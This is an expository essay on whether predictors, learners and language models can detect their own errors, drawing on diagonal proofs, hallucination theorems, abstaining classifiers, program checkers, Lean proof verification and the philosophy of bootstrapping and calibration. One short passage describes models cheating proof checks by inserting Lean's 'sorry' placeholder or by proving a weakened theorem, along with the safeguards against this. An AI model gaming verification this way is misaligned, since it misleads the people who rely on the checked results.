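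Sterkenburg proves that if a predictor learns every computable pattern, no program can approximate its predictions with estimates that only rise towards the true values. If one could, another program could use those estimates to generate a sequence by adding 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passes 50%, inserting a 0, and repeating. The estimate must pass 50% each time, because the predictor learns any computable sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 1s. The true probability is at least as high as the estimate, so the predictor expects a 1 every time a 0 arrives. This happens infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor learns every computable pattern.

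The remaining option is a predictor whose estimates eventually settle but may rise or fall before then. Getting an actual prediction from it requires stopping the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. Sterkenburg adds that the same problem recurs at every higher level of computing power, even for imaginary machines that can solve the halting problem.

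### Why a defeated predictor can still notice

Putnam's construction guarantees that the predictor fails, but the predictor can detect these failures because it sees each digit straight after predicting it. Suppose a check flags the next prediction whenever Laplace's rule gave each of the last ten digits a probability of 50% or less. On the alternating sequence, the check misses the first ten failures and flags every one after that. A predictor that always gave 50% would learn nothing, which Putnam's proof counts as failure, but it would never be confidently wrong.

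Seeing the digit counts as external information, so a predictor that learns of an error this way hasn't found it internally. But the flag on the next prediction is a usable warning, because it appears before the next digit and relies only on the record so far.

The construction can also target the check. For any fixed combination of a computable predictor and a check, a sequence exists on which every unflagged prediction is wrong. This is the closest that this type of argument, called a diagonal proof, comes to establishing a blind spot. The system can still limit itself to at most one missed error on any sequence by flagging everything after its first unflagged failure, but it may then become useless on an easy sequence after one early mistake.

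The failures can also be rare. No program eventually stops making errors on every computable sequence, but Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes one, due to Karlis Podnieks, whose error rate falls to zero on each of them. It works through a numbered list of programs, predicts with one that fits all the digits so far, and drops that program after a wrong prediction. It lengthens the list very slowly, which limits the number of wrong predictions. For a sequence generated by program number 10, it would miss fewer than 1,050 of the first million digits. It avoids the worst of Putnam's construction because it sometimes runs forever without giving a prediction, and a program that always answers can't match its error rate.

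Belot also finds the reverse of a blind spot in some of the most powerful learners, which can be right but unsure. These learners are computable programs that update probabilities by Bayes' rule and learn more than any program that always answers. On some sequences, they eventually get every digit right, yet the probability they give for the next digit keeps returning to nearly 50%, however much data they have seen.

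### The same proof applied to language models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a diagonal proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a widely cited paper about language models. They imagine a world with exactly one correct answer to every question and define a hallucination as any other output. They number all possible questions and all the models in some class, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. They then define the correct answer to question *i* as something other than what model *i* outputs, so every model gets at least one question wrong.

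A small change to the argument gives each model infinitely many errors. If the correct answer to question *i* differs from the outputs of all the models numbered up to *i*, then each model is wrong on the question with its own number and on every later question. Xu and colleagues also apply the argument to any single computable model, and conclude that such models "cannot prevent themselves from hallucinating".

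This conclusion is about eliminating errors. Xu and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination even if the model attaches a reliable warning to it, so their proof doesn't address whether the model could detect the error. They note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but once it answers a question outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some imaginable world.

The correct answers in that imaginary world depend on what the model outputs, unlike real facts such as the United States entering the Second World War in 1941. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, but the proof shows only that every model would be wrong under some possible set of correct answers, not that any particular model is wrong under the real set.

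Xu and colleagues give some real examples, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. There are more than a billion such strings at length 30, and the number doubles with each extra letter. A model whose computing time grows much more slowly than that must eventually fail. But it could calculate from the question that the list is too long, so this error is easy to foresee.

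Later papers have extended the result. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that a second model can't eliminate the errors because the same theorem applies to it. This leaves open whether a second model could catch many of them. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover models that use outside sources of knowledge. Similarly, *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, gives a new proof that hallucination is inevitable but also describes two "escape routes", one based on retrieval.

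The most direct reply comes from Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions but point out that people may almost never ask them. For example, if people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time and so on, all the questions after the twentieth together make up less than one in a million of those asked. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, a suitable training method can make the probability of error as small as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are.

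Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a method that memorises its training examples. The method needs an enormous amount of data because it must see nearly all the short inputs, and there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters made from the 26 letters and a space. The researchers also show that requirements of this size are unavoidable without assumptions about how correct answers relate to each other. Their result therefore undermines the practical case for inevitability without showing how to build a reliable model.

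The memorising method also shows that a system can err without having a blind spot. It returns a blank for any question that isn't in its memory, so it fails on infinitely many questions. But because its training answers are all correct, these blanks are its only errors, and anyone can see that a blank is not an answer.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Writers who think that AI systems can't know their own errors often cite Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The theorems apply to formal theories, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. If a theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then it can neither prove nor refute some of the statements it can express. It also can't prove its own consistency.

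By Löb's theorem, if such a theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. It therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Gödel's result about consistency follows when P is "0 = 1". A consistent theory can't prove that 0 = 1, so it can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to the statement that the theory is consistent.

These results concern a different kind of system from a language model, even though they sound like limits on self-knowledge. The blog post *Machine Learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* stresses that Gödel's first theorem is about theories that meet certain technical conditions. A language model doesn't meet them. The theorem assumes consistency, for example, but a model can output a statement in one conversation and its negation in the next.

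A statement that a theory can't prove or refute is also not an error. For example, the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Suzuki and colleagues observe that a model can answer the question correctly by saying so. Löb's theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't prevent a system from checking one proof at a time. The guarantee would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory can prove anything, including its own consistency.

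Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out what follows for a system that may decline to answer. For a theory of the kind Gödel described, no program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory settles, which is a gap in what it can answer rather than a hidden error. This limit doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can settle every question, although it may take impractically long.

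*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two attempts by Banerjee and colleagues to apply these ideas directly to self-checking. First, they argue that a model can't verify its responses because its training data is incomplete. But this isn't incompleteness in Gödel's sense, because more data could supply the missing facts, while a theory of the kind he described stays incomplete whatever axioms a program adds, as long as it remains consistent. Their second argument reduces detecting hallucinations to the halting problem. This shows that no check can give the right verdict in every case, but a check could respond to the hard cases with a false alarm or by reporting that it can't tell.

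## When one system can catch its own errors

A system that is allowed to answer "I don't know" can avoid all hidden errors if one assumption about its task is true. For some questions, a system can also check its answer by calculation, which requires no assumption about its training data. Both results disprove the claim that a single system must always have blind spots, but only for tasks that meet their conditions.

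### Learners that say "I don't know"

*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) calls a learner "reliable" if it outputs "yes" only when the answer is yes and "no" only when the answer is no. A learner that always outputs "I don't know" would meet this definition, so the paper also requires the learner to be "useful", meaning that after training it very probably outputs "I don't know" on only a small share of inputs.

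Most learners choose one rule that fits their training examples. Rivest and Sloan's learner keeps every candidate rule that fits. If all these rules give the same answer to a new question, that answer must be right, because the true rule is one of them. If they disagree, the learner abstains.

The main example is who counts as a dependant for US income tax, which depends on factors such as age, income and family relationship. The system first learns simple parts of the definition, such as "is my child or my parent", and then how they combine. It keeps a separate list of rules for each part. When it can't classify an unusual relative, such as an underage great-great-great-granddaughter, it can identify which part of the definition is unclear and ask a teacher about it.

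*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption that new inputs resemble the training examples and lets an adversary choose every input. When the learner abstains, it is told the right answer, but it may abstain only a limited number of times. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate.

They illustrate the difference this makes with an agent that repeatedly travels from a start to a finish by one of three routes. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13. A weight of 1 for every feature would explain all the costs it has seen, and would make each of the other routes cost 14. An agent that adopts this estimate will take the middle route forever. The top route actually costs 12, but the agent never takes it, so it never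 sees anything that contradicts its estimate.

A more careful agent checks which costs it can work out from its experience. It has seen stretches with features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), which cost 3 and 1, so a stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are. But the top route includes stretches with features (0, 0, 1), and their cost could be anything. The agent can work out that it doesn't know this cost, so it tries the top route and finds that it has a lower cost. The first agent had the same data, so it could have detected its own error internally.

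### When the true rule is not on the list

The guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the true rule is among the rules a learner can represent. Suppose a learner classifies numbers between 0 and 1, and its designers assume the rule is "positive above some threshold". Its training examples show that 0.3 is negative and 0.5 is positive, so the threshold must lie between them. The learner labels everything below 0.3 negative and everything above 0.5 positive, and it abstains in between. If the assumption is right, it never makes a mistake.

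Now suppose that only numbers from 0.45 to 0.8 are really positive. Both examples fit this rule too, and the learner still calls 0.9 positive, which is now wrong. It gives no warning because every threshold that fits the examples gives the same wrong answer.

Asking for help when unsure doesn't fix this. In Li and colleagues' setting, the learner receives the right answer only when it abstains, and it abstains only on numbers between 0.3 and 0.5. Those answers are all consistent with a threshold at 0.45, so its confidence in its rule grows with each one, and it never abstains on 0.9.

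A label from outside that range would expose the problem. If someone told the learner that 0.9 is negative, no threshold would fit all its examples, and it could conclude that its assumption was false. Random labelled examples would probably reveal the error quickly. If they are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that 20 of them all miss the region above 0.8 is about 1%.

Suppose the designers had assumed less and allowed any rule of the form "positive between two numbers". The learner could still label 0.1 negative with certainty, because any range containing both 0.1 and 0.5 would also contain 0.3. But it would now abstain on 0.9. If the designers had allowed any rule at all, it would abstain on every number it hadn't seen.

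| Rules the learner allows | Answer for 0.1 | Answer for 0.4 | Answer for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive above a threshold | Negative | Don't know | Positive (wrong) |
| Positive between two numbers | Negative | Don't know | Don't know |
| Any rule | Don't know | Don't know | Don't know |

Li and colleagues state the assumption and list removing it as an open problem. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) give a partial solution in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. They show that, without realizability, a learner that may abstain can in theory do as well as the best rule in its class. In the threshold example, the best rule is a threshold at 0.45, which is wrong about every number above 0.8, so a learner that only matches it can still have a blind spot there.

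### The price of never being wrong

A good assumption can reduce how often a cautious system must abstain. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one customer starts fights and another always prevents them, and the owner wants to predict from the group present whether a fight will break out. With 10 customers there are 1,024 possible groups, so an owner who only memorised outcomes might have to say "I don't know" 1,024 times. But an owner who knows there is one troublemaker and one peacemaker has only 90 possible pairs to consider. This owner predicts only when all the remaining pairs lead to the same prediction. Otherwise the owner abstains, and the outcome rules out at least one pair. The owner therefore abstains at most 89 times and never makes a wrong prediction.

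El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that a learner using this strategy, answering only when all the remaining rules agree, answers as often as possible without risking an error. If two of the remaining rules disagree about an input, either could be the true rule, so any answer might be wrong.

They also calculate how often such a learner can answer. With *N* possible rules and *m* random training examples, the share of new inputs it answers is at least 1 − (*N* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*m*, except with probability δ. For 100 rules, 1,000 examples and a δ of 5%, that share is at least about 93%. This assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. If they don't, the learner may abstain much more often, but it still makes no errors as long as the true rule is on its list.

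The formula isn't useful when the number of rules is infinite, and the learner may then have to abstain on every new point. Suppose points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between the arcs. However many examples the learner has seen, it can't be sure of any new point, because some line that fits all the examples separates that point from its neighbours. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this is a worst case. If the points instead come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the learner can eventually answer nearly all of them. It can also make each decision efficiently by adding the new point to its examples, first as a positive and then as a negative. If a straight line can separate the positives from the negatives in both cases, the learner abstains.

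To avoid a few mistakes, a learner may also have to say "I don't know" far more times than it would have been wrong. For example, a lock with 20 switches might open at only one setting. A learner that always predicts "stays shut" will be wrong once, but one that must never be wrong has to say "I don't know" about each new setting until it finds the one that works, which could take 1,048,575 tries. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the worst case for *n* switches as 2ⁿ − 1 and calls the requirement to be absolutely sure "excessively strong".

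Nobody runs large language models so that they abstain whenever the rules that fit their training data disagree, probably because they would almost never answer. A large neural network can represent an enormous number of rules, and for most new inputs, some rule that fits the training data would give a different answer from the others. Developers can narrow the set of rules to get more answers, but then they risk leaving out the true one.

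### Learning to detect errors from examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines what kind of examples a program needs in order to learn to detect a model's false statements. *K* is the set of all true statements, and *G* is the set of everything the model can output. The model hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*. The detector doesn't know *K*, but it has a list of candidate sets that includes *K*, so realizability holds here too.

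The detector receives the members of *K* one by one in an order chosen by an adversary. It can also check whether any particular statement belongs to *G* or to any of the candidate sets. After each example, it outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if every guess is correct from some point on.

In their example, the "statements" are whole numbers, and each candidate set contains the multiples of some number. Suppose *K* is the set of even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, because they are all even, but a model that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd.

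Karbasi and colleagues prove that this task is exactly as hard as identifying *K*, a problem that learning theorists call language identification in the limit. A detector that can identify *K* can check the model's outputs against it. Conversely, anyone with a working detector can identify *K* by testing each candidate set as if it were a model's output. A candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out when that statement appears. If a candidate contains all the true statements and some false ones, the detector rejects it as hallucination. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests is *K*.

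They are wrong to say that no detector exists for the multiples. If *K* is the multiples of some number, that number is the smallest member of *K* and must eventually appear. The detector can treat *K* as the multiples of the smallest number seen so far, and it will be right once that member appears.

A small change makes the task impossible. Suppose *K* is either all the even numbers or the even numbers up to some unknown limit, and the model outputs every even number. The adversary shows the detector the number 2 repeatedly. Since 2 might be the only true statement, the detector must eventually report that the model hallucinates. The adversary then adds 4 and waits until the detector reports this again, then adds 6, and so on. If this continues forever, every even number appears, so *K* is all the even numbers and the model never hallucinates. But the detector has wrongly reported infinitely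 many times that it does.

Most collections of candidate sets have this kind of problem, so Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from correct examples alone is usually impossible. Correct examples can't show where the set of true statements ends, so if the limit is 100, none of them will reveal that 102 is false.

Adding false statements labelled as false solves the problem for every list of candidate sets. The detector now receives every possible statement, marked true or false, and reports that the model hallucinates as soon as it finds a false statement that the model can output. If the limit is 100, the label on 102 is enough to decide. If the model never hallucinates, the detector never reports that it does.

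The detector only looks statements up, so it can't warn about a false statement until someone has labelled that statement or another of the model's false ones. It also judges the model as a whole instead of flagging particular answers. The theorem shows that labels contain the missing information, but it doesn't show that a detector trained on some labelled statements will recognise new errors.

The setting is also highly idealised. Every statement is either true or false, the training examples contain no mistakes, nobody prompts the model, and the detector has unlimited time and computing power. Karbasi and colleagues argue that this strengthens their negative result, since real conditions are harder. But their test is stricter in one way than users need. A model counts as hallucinating if even one of its possible outputs is false, and a detector that caught 99% of false statements could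 still fail. They suggest studying the easier question of whether the share of false statements exceeds some limit.

### Checking an answer by calculation

People often check a subtraction by adding the result to the number they subtracted. They can do this without knowing where they usually make mistakes or having seen labelled examples of wrong subtractions. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed this idea into a theory of program checkers.

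According to UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, a checker must always accept the answers of a program that is correct on every input, and it must reject any wrong answer with very high probability. A grant summary on Grantome explains that the checker may find a suspect program's errors by running that same program on related inputs and comparing the results.

The standard example is a test by Rūsiņš Freivalds for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose a program outputs *C* as the product of matrices *A* and *B*. A checker can test this without calculating *AB*. It picks a column *r* of random 0s and 1s, calculates *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and rejects *C* if they differ.

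Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program's answer, *C*, has 51 in place of 50. If *r* is (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. If *r* is (0, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the checker catches it. The checker catches this error whenever the second entry of *r* is 1, which is half the time.

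The test misses a wrong product at most half the time, and the University of Washington's *Lecture 13* explains why. If *C* is wrong, the difference *AB* − *C* has at least one nonzero entry. The test multiplies that entry by one of the random digits. Whatever the other digits are, changing this one from 0 to 1 changes the result, so the test can miss the error for at most one of the two values.

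A correct product always passes, so a rejection proves there is an error. Repeating the test with fresh random digits lowers the chance of missing an error to at most 1/2ᵏ after *k* rounds (UIUC lecture slides, 2019), which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking take about 60 million.

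This chance of a miss applies to every wrong product, however the program came up with it. A confidence score that catches 95% of errors in a trial may still have a blind spot, because it may miss every error of one kind. Freivalds' test can't have one, because the checker picks new random digits after the program has answered, so no wrong answer is certain to be missed. The test is also internal, since it uses only the two matrices and the claimed product.

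Some programs can make checking easier by producing a certificate, extra output that shows why the answer is right. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes how this works for sorting a list of numbers. Checking that the output is in order isn't enough, because a program given 3, 1, 2 could return 1, 1, 1. So the program also reports where each number in the output came from in the original list. The checker confirms that the program used every original position exactly once and that the numbers match. Users then have to trust only the checker, which is short enough for people to prove correct.

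Some answers are hard to prove. An example that meets a set of logical conditions is easy to check and proves that they can all be met at once, but a proof that they can't may be impractically long. A system can still avoid a blind spot in such cases by treating any answer without a proof it can check as unconfirmed, though it may flag many right answers.

### Models that prove their answers

Proof assistants extend this kind of checking to almost any statement in formal mathematics. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. In the proof assistant Lean, a component called the kernel does the final check, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician or an unreliable language model.

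The difficulty used to be writing the proofs. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* reports that a proof about a 1,000-line piece of a compiler took a 10,000-line script and more than a year of an expert's work. Language models now write formal proofs themselves. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. A model answers the question several times in ordinary language.
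2. A translator turns the question and each distinct answer into a formal statement.
3. A prover tries to write a proof of each statement, and Lean checks it.

For example, if asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100, the model might give two answers, 5,050 and 5,000. The translator writes a statement for each, and only the statement with 5,050 has a proof.

Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magenta*, combined a small open model with Lean, and the system solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof can fail because of an error in the mathematics or only in the Lean code, so a failed proof is a warning but doesn't show that the answer is wrong. The system estimates which kind of error is more likely and sends the attempt back for the appropriate repair.

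Proofs can replace external labels in training. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a model answers each question several times, and a Lean proof determines whether the most common answer is correct.

These systems need protection against cheating. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof, so the procedure in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* searches each proof for such words before checking it. A model can also change a theorem's conditions and prove an easier theorem. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) prevents this by taking only the proof from the model's response and attaching it to the original statement.

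Amit and colleagues introduced Self-Proving Models in 2024. Such a model answers a question, then has to get a fixed checking program, the verifier, to accept the answer by responding to its queries instead of writing out a proof. The method comes from the theory of interactive proofs, whose key requirement is soundness. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines soundness as a limit on the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the prover (here, the model) uses. A model with severe blind spots could therefore fail to prove many things, but the verifier would very rarely accept a false claim from it.

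The guarantee assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a human verifier does not. People also have to design the verifier for each kind of problem, which *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) names as a limitation of the approach.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what the person asking intended. For example, subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. If a model used natural numbers to represent a bank balance, it could give a valid proof that a customer who has £3 and spends £5 ends up with £0, when the customer is actually £2 overdrawn.

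Lean checks that a formal statement is well formed before anyone tries to prove it. This catches statements that make no sense, such as one that adds a number to a sentence, but "3 − 5 = 0" passes. Contradictory conditions can pass too, and they are especially dangerous because they allow a model to prove anything. Sometimes the original question is flawed. In a study of 100 conjectures, two answers exploited conditions missing from the question.

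Leang and colleagues use a separate judge to decide whether each formal statement preserves the meaning of the original problem, but that decision is not itself proved. If the same model writes the formal statement and judges it, one misreading of the problem can affect both steps. Using a different model as the judge may improve the check, but the check is then no longer internal to a single system.

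Most everyday questions also depend on facts that no proof can supply. If a model's proof started from the false premise that the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in December 1942, Lean would accept the conclusion that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942.

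## Why a source cannot establish its reliability from its own outputs

Most everyday answers depend on remembered facts, and a proof checker can't establish whether a system's memory is reliable. The system could answer 1,000 test questions and grade its own answers. But if it grades them from the same memory, it will mark every answer correct, including the wrong ones. Philosophers call treating such a score as evidence of reliability "bootstrapping", and they disagree about what exactly is wrong with it.

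### The driver and the fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000, and Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* sets out its steps. A driver called Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She combines the reading with this belief and concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does the same every day, whatever the reading, without ever looking in the tank, and eventually concludes that the gauge is reliable because it has been right every time.

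Vogel was criticising reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Under reliabilism, if the gauge works, each of Roxanne's beliefs about the fuel is justified, and so is whatever she correctly infers from them. She therefore gets a justified belief that the gauge is reliable without any independent check. The problem arises even without generalising from many days. If she knew at the start that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single reading would be enough to "confirm" that it was always right. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that lets people learn from a source before they have reason to think it reliable.

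Titelbaum's diagnosis is that Roxanne's test could never have come out badly. He calls such a test a "no-lose investigation" and defines it by three conditions:

- At the start, the person has no justification for believing some claim.
- She knows that the investigation won't give her any justification for denying it.
- She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify it.

He illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. The king still has no good reason to believe the stories, because he would have heard similar ones either way.

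Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because people who check whether they are conscious can only get the answer "yes", yet they know that they are conscious. Titelbaum replies that this case doesn't meet his first condition, that the person starts with no justification for the belief, since people never lacked justification for believing they are conscious. Roxanne's case does meet it, because she started with no justification for trusting her gauge.

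Requiring independent evidence for every source before trusting it would prevent bootstrapping, but that evidence would have to come from another source, which would need evidence of its own. If Roxanne checks the gauge with a dipstick, she relies on her eyesight. James Van Cleve concludes that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. Crispin Wright instead argues that people are entitled to rely on a few fundamental faculties, such as perception, without any evidence that they work. A fuel gauge isn't one of these, so Roxanne needs evidence that it works. On Wright's view, nobody can bootstrap their way to trusting perception, because they were already entitled to trust it.

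The philosopher David James Barnett takes a stricter view. He argues that nobody may appeal to a questionable source on any matter, so Roxanne goes wrong as soon as she forms a belief about the fuel from the gauge.

Some basic trust is unavoidable for a machine too. Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication, for example, relies on the computer's own arithmetic. But if that arithmetic works, a wrong product is unlikely to keep passing, so repeated passes are evidence that the product is correct. The objection to bootstrapping therefore applies only to internal checks that would give the same verdict whether the answers were right or wrong.

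### Certainty about one's own calibration

A similar problem arises in probability theory. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible course of events and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. The forecaster is "coherent" if the probabilities obey the rules of probability theory. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's result before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

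Suppose that every evening the forecaster names a temperature that they think tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. They have already taken all the earlier results into account, so to them each new day is like a toss of a fair coin. They must therefore put the chance that the maximum will exceed their figure on at least 80 of the next 100 days at less than one in a billion, and the chance that it will do so on 80% of days in the long run at zero.

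The theorem covers any selection of days, such as those with a 30% forecast of rain, as long as the forecaster decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather. Among the selected days up to day *k*, let πₖ be the average forecast and pₖ the share on which it rained. If infinitely many days are selected, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the event that pₖ − πₖ converges to zero.

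A coherent forecaster's certainty of being calibrated follows from the forecaster's own probabilities, so it isn't evidence that those probabilities are any good. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and so must be certain of being calibrated, but one of their forecasts will probably be wrong within days. Kadane doesn't find Dawid's theorem troubling, because it concerns the infinite long run and no finite record can contradict it.

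Dawid was more worried, because real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and no realistic forecaster has complete faith in their own record. If it has rained on only 20% of the days when a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, it seems sensible to lower the next 30% forecast. But under the theory, a coherent forecaster cannot do this, because they have already allowed for the record in arriving at 30%. Dawid thought forecasters should revise their probabilities anyway. He compared forecasters to a medical diagnosis program, whose users never thought it infallible and will modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality.

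In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot turns this worry into an objection ("orgulity" means pride). Every forecaster who follows a fixed rule is badly calibrated on some sequences. For example, it might snow on exactly the days when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, much as in Putnam's construction.

In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot proves that calibration failures are typical in a technical sense, which he explains with a game. Two players build an endless weather record by taking turns to add as many days as they like. The first wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the second wants to prevent this. The second player can always win by adding enough badly forecast days at each turn to outweigh all the earlier ones. Yet a Bayesian forecaster gives zero probability to the set of records on which they would fail. Belot thinks a reasonable person may suspect that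 the actual record will be one of these, and he objects that Bayesianism rules out this modesty.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that Belot's standard is itself immodest. In the same technical sense, sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at one half are rare, so anyone who treated a coin as fair would count as arrogant. A forecaster who gave zero probability to everything rare in this sense would have to be certain that the share of heads will keep returning to nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot never endorsed such strong conditions and that his argument has a better version. Whichever side is right about modesty, good and bad forecasters share the same certainty, so no one can use it to tell them apart.

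The result also depends on feedback, which a language model usually lacks when it answers a series of questions. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) examines forecasters who never learn the outcomes. When the order of the events makes no difference, these forecasters expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to be a good judge who gets 90% of answers right or a poor one who gets 50% right. Their confidence in each answer should be the average, 70%. Yet they can be sure, without contradiction, that 70% won't match their long-run results, because they will get either 90% or 50% right. A reasoner without correct answers to check against can therefore coherently doubt its own calibration, but this doubt doesn't show whether its confidence is too high or too low.

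### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid's forecaster is certain of being calibrated but may be wrong. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes a forecaster who is calibrated whatever happens, even if they know nothing about the weather. The forecaster picks each forecast partly at random, for example giving a 70% chance of rain with probability one third and a 50% chance otherwise. The weather can depend on all the earlier forecasts, but not on that day's random choice.

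*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) sketches a proof that a forecaster can stay close to calibrated without knowing how nature chooses the weather. The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew nature's random procedure could stay close to calibrated by calculating the chance of rain each day and rounding it to the nearest permitted forecast. The minimax theorem of game theory then guarantees that a single randomised strategy does just as well against every procedure nature might use.

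This is less surprising because calibration requires so little. If dry and wet days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, like the model that attached 70% to every answer.

Stricter tests don't fully solve the problem. Some tests run for a fixed number of days and very probably pass anyone who knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that someone who knows nothing about the weather can very probably pass any such test too, if they know how it works. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, even when an outsider who knows the true outcomes measures it.

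### What a reasoner can learn alone

Roxanne's situation is unusually restricted. Titelbaum supposes that her brother drives the car or adds fuel each day, so she can't learn anything about the gauge from patterns in its readings. In Barnett's version, she can't remember whether she filled the tank recently. If these restrictions were lifted, she could learn something about the gauge's reliability without looking in the tank. For example, if the gauge read "half" on Monday and "full" on Tuesday, and she remembered that nobody had added fuel, then either the gauge or her memory would be wrong.

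A contradiction like this proves that at least one belief is false but doesn't show which one. Finding no contradiction doesn't prove that all the beliefs are true. If a gauge always reads ten litres too high, its reading will still fall by the right amount on every journey, so it will agree with her memory of how far she has driven. She may discover the fault only when the car runs out of fuel with the gauge showing ten litres.

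The author in the preface paradox knows that she has made mistakes, even though she has found no contradiction in her book. If the book makes 300 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is about 95%. Yet if she is justified in believing each claim, it seems she could combine them and justifiably believe that the book contains no mistakes. *The preface paradox and the problem of easy knowledge* notes that everyone faces this problem, whereas philosophers usually think that bootstrapping is a problem only for those who say we can gain knowledge from a source without first verifying it.

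The author can act on what she knows, for instance by avoiding any conclusion that requires all 300 claims to be true. But she learned her error rate from corrections that readers sent in, which are external labels. She couldn't have learned it by rereading her books with the same beliefs that produced them.

Some truths about a person's ignorance are logically impossible for that person to know. One example is "The bank has closed, and Ann doesn't know it." If Ann knew this, she would know that the bank had closed, and the second half of the sentence would be false. So she can't know it, although her neighbour can, which makes it a blindspot for Ann in Roy Sorensen's strict sense.

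Such blindspots don't stop Ann from finding out that the bank has closed. She can walk past it and see the notice on the door, and the sentence is then false. Sorensen's argument shows only that she can't know this fact about her ignorance while the ignorance lasts. Groups have such blindspots too, since no team can know that "the bank has closed, and nobody on this team knows it". The argument therefore gives no reason to think that a single system is worse off than several.

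### Whether imagined disagreement is independent

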